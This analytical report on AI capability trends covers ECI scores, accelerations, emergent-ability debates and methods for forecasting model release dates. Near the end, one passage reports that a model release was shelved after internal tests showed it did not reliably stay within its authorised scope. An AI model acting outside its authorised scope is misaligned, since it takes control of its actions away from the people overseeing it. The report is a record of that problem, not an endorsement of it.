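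| Model | Earlier records in the trend | Line on release date | Score | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 129.8 | 142.7 | 12.9 points, or 5.6 years, ahead |
| o1 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 135.6 | 142.7 | 7.0 points, or 7 months, ahead |
| GPT-5 | o1-mini to o3-pro | 150.5 | 150.0 | 0.5 points, or 2 weeks, behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 165.3 | 167 | 1.7 points, or 6 weeks, ahead |

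The two rows for o1 differ only in whether the trend line includes GPT-4. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, so the line that includes it rises by only 2.3 points a year, and at that rate 12.9 points is more than five years of progress. Without GPT-4, the line rises by 11.5 points a year and the jump equals seven months of progress.

With either starting point, o1 was a jump. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for models without reasoning was 139.2 when o1 came out, more than three points below o1's score. But a question like "will any model be a year ahead of trend?" would have resolved yes with one starting point and no with the other. The question therefore has to name the models or dates that define the earlier trend, and a margin in points is safer than one in months.

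### A smooth index and a sudden benchmark

Astra's progress looks much more like a jump on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games with hidden rules. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 7.8%, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. All three scores are on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra's result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

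He could be right about the benchmark even though the index rose steadily, because the curve that links ECI scores to benchmark scores is S-shaped. If ARC-AGI-3 had a difficulty of 166 on the ECI and a slope of 0.5, Epoch AI's formula would give Opus 4.6 (155.0 on the index) a score of 0.4%, Sol (161.1) 7.8% and Astra (167) 62%. The index rises by about six points at each step, but the benchmark score rises by seven percentage points and then by 54 (calculated for this reference).

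A curve with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three scores, so the close match doesn't prove that ARC-AGI-3 follows this curve. It does show that such a jump can happen without a sudden change in general capability. A steeper slope makes the rise look more sudden. At the current trend, a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in about seven and a half months with a slope of 0.5, 18 months with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, and almost four years with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 (calculated for this reference).

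On ARC-AGI-3, the departure test gives different results depending on the scale. On the percentage scale, a straight line from Opus 4.6 to Sol, extended to Astra's launch, predicts a score of about 10%, which puts Astra three years ahead of trend. In log-odds, a straight line through the same two models puts Astra three and a half months ahead (calculated for this reference). Two models make a weak trend, but adding more wouldn't remove the difference. On a percentage scale, a straight line will nearly always show a leap when scores start to rise from the flat bottom of a benchmark's curve, and a slowdown when they get close to the top.

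An index can also hide a real jump in one kind of task. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on a version of the ECI built from mathematics benchmarks, but only 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for Sol. The gain is modest, but Astra also cut the time per task from 75 minutes to about 40, which the score doesn't measure. Someone who runs the model all day may care more about the time saved than about the seven points.

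### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about earlier language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' scores.

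Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, its score is 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60% (calculated for this reference). The score rises sharply even though accuracy per digit improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

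Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that some jumps can still be forecast. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and Snell and colleagues could use these models to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times the computation.

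A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a ten-digit number has no use for one with only nine correct digits. But such a jump doesn't show that the underlying skill, or AI in general, suddenly began to improve faster.

### What many small releases change

Suppose a company improves its model by 14 ECI points over a year. It can release the whole improvement at once or in seven steps of two points. Either way, the score at the end of the year is the same, and the points on a graph of scores against dates lie on the same line.

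Measures based on rank do change, because the company sets one record in one case and up to seven in the other. If a rival's model falls in between, the lead may change hands several times. The number of lead changes reflects how often companies release models more than how fast the models improve.

People's impressions of progress also depend on how it is divided among releases, because they usually compare a model with the one they used last month. If a single release adds 140 Elo points, voters prefer the new model to the old one 69% of the time. If the same gain is spread over seven releases of 20 points each, voters prefer each model to its predecessor only 53% of the time, a difference few users would notice (calculated for this reference).

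A large improvement over a company's previous model can also mean that the previous model was weak. In *AI #192*, Zvi thought Gemini 4 Carbon looked like a large leap over Argon, which Google had announced two weeks earlier, but he also judged that Argon was not quite a frontier model. Comparing Carbon only with Argon would give an implausibly fast rate of progress. The departure test avoids this problem because it compares each model with the whole frontier at its release date.

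The release schedule can still affect the test. Between releases the frontier score stays flat while the underlying trend keeps rising, so on average the score is below the trend by half the gain between releases. If the trend rises 14 points a year, the average shortfall is 7 points with yearly releases and 0.6 with monthly ones. If the industry switched from yearly to monthly releases, the average frontier score would rise by 20.4 points from one year to the next, instead of 14, even though progress hadn't sped up (calculated for this reference).

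Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) draws straight lines between successive records, so that the frontier rises gradually instead of staying flat until the next record-setting model launches. It also measures some of its forecasting errors day by day, so that periods with many releases don't count for more than periods with few.

Data from inside the companies would help more. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. If companies dated each value by the end of training, outsiders could see improvements that hadn't yet reached a product. But a base model has only been through the first stage of training, so its perplexity wouldn't reflect most of what made o1 better than GPT-4o.

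### How Epoch AI detected faster growth since 2024

A jump moves one model above the line, while an acceleration makes the line itself steeper. Epoch AI has looked for an acceleration twice.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis used the 17 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year until then and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, nearly twice as fast.

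A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared them on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by odds of roughly 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch AI redrew the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

There probably was an acceleration, but its date and size are uncertain. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The analysis also didn't test a smooth, continuously steepening curve, which could be mistaken for two lines.

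In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is much closer to what forecasters do than measuring how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to.

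On three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the speed-up was a single event or is still going on. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts more than about a year ahead, because straight lines imply steady progress from here, while a curve such as a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating.

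The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works best. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may have sped up less, or not at all.

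It isn't certain that reasoning models caused the faster growth. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, points out that time horizons started to grow faster around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI itself says the split isn't clean, because companies changed several things about their training within a few months.

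The evidence for the speed-up was also thin at first. According to another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six models, and METR's January 2026 update confirmed it with more models and new tasks. The post predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it as quickly.

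Growth can also accelerate without any one group speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd gives the example of AI company revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026, although the total looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart. Similarly, if reasoning models improve faster than other models from the start, the capability frontier could bend upwards when they take the lead, even though neither group has changed pace.

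Another change of pace may show up inside a company before it does in public scores. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer models Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders can't rerun the calculation, and METR itself thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

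### Was GPT-5 a disappointment?

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, critics and defenders mostly agreed that it was a small improvement on the models just before it, but they disagreed about what that meant.

Marcus's essay *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025) compares the model with the expectations OpenAI had raised over more than two years and with xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, which he thought GPT-5 barely beat. Wildeford also called GPT-5 incremental, but said it was on trend.

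The ECI supports both views. GPT-5 scored 3.1 points more than Grok 4 and 2.5 points more than the previous record holder, o3-pro. The gain over o3-pro is about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (calculated for this reference), so the step was, if anything, smaller than Licato's "GPT-4.2" implies. But o3-pro had come out only 58 days earlier, and the trend predicts a gain of about 2.5 points over that time.

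Whether a new model is on trend depends on earlier scores and their dates, not on how much improvement people hoped for. A reader in 2023 who expected GPT-5 to be a huge advance on GPT-4 got one, but most of that advance had already arrived in models such as o1 and o3.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quoted at the time, made this argument more strongly. He thought that frontier models had improved more between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and o3 in April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were fooling themselves. In Epoch AI's extended data, o3 is 19.5 points above GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-3 isn't in the data, but InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, is 21.2 points below GPT-4 (both differences calculated for this reference). InstructGPT's interval is more than 30 points wide, so we can't tell from the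 index which step was bigger. Ball's point about a slowdown doesn't depend on that comparison, because 19.5 points in a year is fast on this index.

A result that is on trend can still be a good reason to change a forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025), although he thought progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate. He had taken seriously the possibility of much faster progress, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by then, but GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

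To see why this matters, suppose somebody gives a 25% chance to a sharp acceleration and 75% to the old trend. Suppose also that a result like GPT-5's has a 10% chance if there is an acceleration and a 60% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an acceleration falls to

(0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 5%

The forecaster's trend line hasn't moved, but the average of her possible dates for very capable AI is now later because the early dates have become much less likely (calculated for this reference). Someone who never believed in the acceleration would have had nothing to revise. Greenblatt and Wildeford could therefore interpret the same score the same way and still react differently.

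### The plateau question

Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* collected separate forecasts of a plateau for three companies. At one point forecasters gave a 20% chance of a plateau with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 18% with Google's Gemini 2 Ultra and 9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.

GPT-5 was only two weeks behind the trend, so it did not show a plateau if a plateau means falling below the trend. Gemini 2 Ultra is another example of the weakness of using product names in forecasts, because Epoch AI's table lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro but no Ultra.

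A resolver could see either rapid progress or a plateau in Claude Opus 4, depending on which earlier model they compare it with. It scored 16.5 points more than Claude 3 Opus, the previous model with "Opus" in its name, which is a gain of 13.5 points a year. But it scored only 1.2 points more than Anthropic's best earlier model, the three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a gain of about 5 points a year (calculated for this reference).

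A plateau also takes time to establish, because the frontier is flat between any two records. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI's prediction interval didn't rise above that score until 17 September, so a flat frontier would have been consistent with the old trend for 100 days (calculated for this reference). Astra came out two weeks before the end of that period. Even a long plateau can end, as the one after GPT-4 did.

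A workable question would set both a period and a minimum gain. For example, it could define a plateau as a gain of less than 7 points, half the current yearly trend, in the 12 months after a named model's release. The frontier rose by 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5's release, and Anthropic's own best score rose by 12.9 points in the year after Claude Opus 4's release (calculated for this reference). A plateau question about either model would have resolved no, without anyone having to judge how impressive the models were.

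## What a smooth trend implies for the date of the next major release

The date of the next major release can mean the day a released model first reaches some level of capability, or the day a developer gives a model the next whole version number. A steady trend helps a great deal in forecasting the first date and much less in forecasting the second.

### When the frontier reaches a threshold

If the frontier score rises at a constant rate, then

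waiting time = gap / rate

To match GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, a model has to score 13.24 points above GPT-5 on the ECI. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that takes 13.24 / 14 = 0.946 years, or 345 days. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives 18 July 2026. The first model to pass the threshold was Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 on Lee's early figures. Anthropic released it around 1 September, so the formula's date was about six weeks too early (calculated for this reference).

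The larger gap, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is 23.81 points. The frontier would be that far above GPT-5 on 20 April 2027 if it rose 14 points a year, or on 1 February 2027 at 16 points a year, which is roughly the rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra (calculated for this reference).

The frontier may already have reached 173.8. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, came out on 9 November 2026, 12 weeks before the earlier of the two dates and more than five months before the later one. A question with a threshold of 173.8 that accepts the latest published score has resolved yes, but the probability that the model really repeated the old gap is close to 50%.

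One point on the ECI corresponds to 26 days at the current rate (calculated for this reference), so a small error on the index can shift a forecast date by weeks.

### The wait for a model to come out

The trend line will usually reach a threshold on a day when no company releases a model, so the forecaster has to add to that date the wait for the next record-setting model. If records come at even intervals, that wait averages half an interval.

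The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Lee's count that the top model on the ECI had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. The table adds half of that, about 25 days, to the dates from the formula (calculated for this reference).

| Threshold | Rate (points a year) | Trend reaches threshold | With average wait for a release |
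|---|---|---|---|
| 163.2 | 14 | 18 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| 163.2 | 16 | 5 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| 173.8 | 14 | 20 April 2027 | 15 May 2027 |
| 173.8 | 16 | 1 February 2027 | 26 February 2027 |

Half an interval is too short when releases are uneven, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose two records come every 100 days. If they are 50 days apart, the average wait is 25 days. If the gaps are 10 and 90 days, there is a 90% chance of landing in the long gap, where the wait averages 45 days, and a 10% chance of landing in the short one, where it averages 5. The overall average is 41 days. In general,

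average wait = average of the squared intervals / (2 × average interval)

The 12 intervals between the ECI records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 range from 16 to 104 days and average 53. The formula gives an average wait of 32 days, about a week more than the simple rule (calculated for this reference).

Companies bunch their releases. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 models on the 10th, 12th and 18th, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th. If the trend had reached a threshold on 8 November, the wait for the next release would have been only a day, but if it had reached the threshold on the 19th, the wait could have been long.

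The wait at 163.2 had a different cause. Claude Fable 5 missed the threshold by 0.8 points on 9 June 2026, and the next record came 84 days later. The trend line reached the threshold in July, but the strong models released that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both scored between 161 and 162. The forecaster is waiting for a model that beats the threshold, and a busy month of releases may not include one. Scatter can also shorten the wait, since a model well above the line can cross the threshold before the line does.

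Testing adds a shorter delay, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score. For Claude Fable 5 this took at most a week. ProPakistani reproduces a 16 June post about the record, written seven days after the model's release.

### How wide the range of dates is

An error in the gap, unlike an error in the rate, moves the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. That amount is the error divided by the rate. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a standard error of 4.7 points, which moves the date by four months at the current rate.

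An error in the rate shifts the projected date more for distant thresholds. Using 16 points a year instead of 14 makes the date for 163.2 earlier by 43 days and the date for 173.8 earlier by 78 days (calculated for this reference).

Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record implies a range of dates for crossing a given score. The interval's upper edge reaches 163.24 around 19 March 2026 and its lower edge around 8 October, so a record-setting model would have had about a 5% chance of passing that threshold if released in March and about a 95% chance if released in October. The actual crossing, in early September, falls inside this range. For 173.81, the range runs from about 7 November 2026 to around August 2027, if the lower edge keeps rising as it does at the end of Epoch AI's table (all dates calculated for this reference).

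Even when a line fits past data very closely, the range for one generational gap is about nine months wide. A forecaster in August 2025 would have faced a wider range, because Epoch AI fitted this line to models released up to June 2026.

The starting score can change too. In June 2026, ProPakistani gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 160. By September, Epoch AI listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. A 1.5-point shift equals more than five weeks of progress on the trend (calculated for this reference).

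### Why the trend doesn't date a name

Turning the formula around gives the improvement to expect from a release:

gain = rate × time since the previous release

At 14 points a year, a model released two years after a company's last one would be 28 points better. After 392 days, the time between GPT-5 and Astra, the expected gain is 15 points. After 56 days, the average time between OpenAI's releases in that period, it is 2.1 points (calculated for this reference). All these models would lie on the same trend line, so the line can't be used to identify any of them as a new generation.

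A forecaster who wants to predict when a model with a particular name will be released therefore also needs a rule for when a company starts a new version number. The table tests several such rules on GPT-6 by applying each to GPT-5's release date and comparing the result with Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 (calculated for this reference).

| Rule for when GPT-6 comes | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|
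| after twice the wait from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 27 May 2030 | 3.7 years late |
| after the same wait as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1 January 2028 | 16 months late |
| after the same gain as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 20 April 2027 | 7½ months late |
| after the same gain as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 18 July 2026 | 7 weeks early |

The rules based on gains did better than the rules based on waits. The last rule did best, but nobody had a strong reason to choose it in advance, since the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more recent and was also between whole-numbered versions.

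### The interval-doubling rule

The first rule in the table comes from a discussion on LessWrong in February 2025. A commenter listed the waits between OpenAI's early models: 248 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 469 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 1,020 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each wait was about twice as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern put GPT-5's release around 20 September 2028.

GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, more than three years earlier than if the wait had doubled again. The next wait, to GPT-6, was less than half as long again. The three intervals between GPT-1 and GPT-4 give only two ratios, which is very little evidence that waits double each time, and continued doubling would soon produce waits of decades.

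The commenter extrapolated a 2028 release date for GPT-5 to show that long waits were nothing new and so weren't evidence of a recent slowdown. They didn't really expect GPT-5 to take that long. Altman had just said that it would come within months, and the commenter thought o1 was already a good enough successor to GPT-4.

There is a sensible idea behind the rule, which is that each generation used to need far more computation than the last. Suppose a generation means M times as much training computation, and the computation that a company can afford grows by a factor of k each year. Then

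years between generations = ln M / ln k

With M = 100, generations come 4.2 years apart if computation triples every year and two years apart if it grows tenfold every year (calculated for this reference). The waits stay constant as long as k does, and each is double the last only if growth in computation keeps slowing down. The commenter who had listed the waits later made a similar point, saying that steady gains require exponentially growing investment and that the companies were investing on that scale.

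Another participant argued that the product called GPT-5 wouldn't be the real GPT-5, which by the old standard would be a language model at least 100 times as big as GPT-4. The data centres then coming into use might make such a model possible in 2026. This definition is consistent, but it leads to very different dates. In late 2025, a Metaculus question listed beside H559's had a median of 31 May 2029 for the release of a model trained with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, or two steps of 100 times each. On the same page, the median for a model named GPT-6 was two years earlier.

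### Forecasts for GPT-6

The Metaculus question about GPT-6's release drew few forecasters, and its median fluctuated. Three copies from late 2025, saved alongside H559's and lbiii's questions about GPT-5, show the following forecasts. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Forecasters | Median | Range | Median minus actual launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 187 days |
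| 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 245 days |
| 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 266 days |

Astra's launch on 3 September came before the start of all three ranges. If the ranges cover the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on Metaculus, the forecasters gave a date that early about a one-in-four chance, so the result was not a shock. The result also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI dates the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, which falls inside the first range and outside the other two.

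The medians lie on either side of 20 April 2027, the date when the trend would have repeated the gain in score from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Some forecasters may have reasoned this way, or they may just have assumed a wait somewhat shorter than the last one. The trend was close, predicting a score of about 165 for the first days of September 2026, and Astra got 167. The forecasts missed because OpenAI used the next major version number after a smaller gain than last time.

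Forecasts of the score itself have so far been much more accurate than the Metaculus forecasts of GPT-6's date, which were made about as far in advance. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's market on the highest ECI score of the year gave 29% to the band from 170 to 175, more than to any other band. Spreading the probability evenly within each band gives a median of about 172. The record in November was 174, and the two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the current trend (calculated for this reference). The record could still rise before the end of the year, and Epoch AI has changed its method since March.

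Forecasts of when a named model will be released improve near the launch because forecasters can use leaks and announcements. The final median on lbiii's question about GPT-5's availability was 12 August 2025, five days after the actual release.

### What determined the dates

Competition can bring a release forward by weeks. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, Altman responded by pausing less important projects and moving teams onto OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and four weeks after GPT-5.1.

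GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.2, scored 155.07, and the trend line's value for its release date is 154.96. Rushing the release changed its date, but the score was still about what a forecaster using the trend line would have expected for the new date. This is only one case, and the model is among the 13 to which Epoch AI fitted the line, but it shows how a forecaster could be right about the trend and still not know that a release was coming in December.

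OpenAI had reacted similarly at the start of that year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nolan quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". When asked about GPT-5 in March 2024, Altman had explained the delay by saying that OpenAI had many other important things to release first.

Product plans had a large effect on GPT-5's release date because OpenAI had decided to merge its two lines of models under that name. On 12 February 2025, Altman said that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were "weeks/months" away. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 after 176 days, so the phrase was accurate but of little use for predicting the month of either release.

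Computation and cost also affect release dates. Nolan mentions several reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's new model was behind schedule and more expensive than expected. Outsiders can see some of these limits, for example when a company builds a data centre, but they rarely know when a training run will start or whether it will succeed.

Safety problems also held back releases in 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The next Astra, GPT-6.2, came out in November. A curve fitted to benchmark scores could not have predicted this. A hold can also distort the frontier, because improvements due in October reach the public with the following model instead. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 174, level with Claude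 Fable 5.2 and five points above the first Astra, which scored 169 on the same edition of the index (up from 167 in September). The trend predicts a gain of only 2.9 points over 75 days (calculated for this reference). The missing release and measurement error may each explain part of the difference.

Governments can also interrupt access. The US directive of June 2026 cut off public access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. If the directive had come a week earlier, it would probably have delayed the release.

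Some releases are as much about price as about capability. In its announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI claims the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%. A company might release such a model for the savings alone, and the ECI doesn't measure cost.

### How a trend can still help to date a release

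Companies can choose any name at any time, but they have reasons to stay close to the trend. A company that uses a new number too soon invites the criticism that GPT-5 received, and if it waits too long, its flagship falls behind those of its rivals. The capability gain between whole-number versions may therefore be more regular than the time between them. The table gives seven examples, using Epoch AI's dates and scores, with the September figure of 167 for Astra. The differences were calculated for this reference.

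| Step | Days | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 233 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 448 | 16.5 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 91 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro | 342 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 | 383 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 17.0 |

The longest wait is almost ten times the shortest, while the largest gain is only 3.4 times the smallest. Five of the seven gains are between 16 and 24 points.

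Someone who noticed this in late November 2025 could have used the first five steps to predict GPT-6's release date. Their median gain is 16.5 points, which takes 430 days at 14 points a year. Counting from GPT-5, that gives 11 October 2026, 38 days after the actual launch and much closer than any of the Metaculus medians (calculated for this reference). The test makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because it uses scores from September 2026 and because the rule was chosen after the result was known. The regularity might also be a coincidence, since it rests on a handful of cases from four companies.

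The rule gives a broad forecast for GPT-7. The median gain of all seven steps is 17 points, which puts GPT-7 around 20 November 2027. The smallest gain would put it in March 2027 and the largest in May 2028 (calculated for this reference). The forecast assumes that OpenAI keeps pace with the frontier and continues to number its models. Even if both assumptions hold, the forecast is a starting point, and a forecaster should abandon it as soon as there is real news about the model.

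The trend is more useful for ruling out unlikely claims. If it were rumoured in early 2027 that a new model was 20 points ahead of the record, a forecaster could calculate that this is 17 months of progress and ask for strong evidence. A forecaster can also use an announced launch date to make a rough estimate of a model's score before anyone has tested it.

### If growth speeds up or slows down

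All these dates assume a constant rate. If progress is accelerating, the simple formula gives dates that are too late, and the error grows quickly with distance. Suppose the rate starts at r and rises exponentially, multiplying by e^c each year. The waiting time T for a gap g is then

T = ln(1 + cg/r) / c

If progress starts at 14 points a year and that rate doubles every two years (c = 0.35), a gap of 23.8 points takes 16 months to close, compared with 20 at a constant rate. Two such gaps take 27 months, compared with 41 (calculated for this reference). The choice between a straight line and a curve affects the forecast less than the wait for a release and the scatter of the scores when a threshold is about a year away, but more than either when it is three years away.

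According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the ECI frontier rose 1.9 times as fast as before, a 17-point gain would take about eight months instead of 15 (calculated for this reference). But faster research at one company needn't speed up the whole frontier by the same factor. Companies may also respond to faster progress by making each generation a bigger improvement, in which case new version numbers wouldn't come any sooner.

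A slowdown would have a larger effect on the release date. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, a 17-point gain would take 2.8 years, and GPT-7 would arrive in mid-2029. Forecasters would have some warning of a slowdown. If the frontier had been on the trend line at Astra's launch and slowed to 6 points a year just afterward, it would have fallen below Epoch AI's prediction interval in about six months (calculated for this reference).
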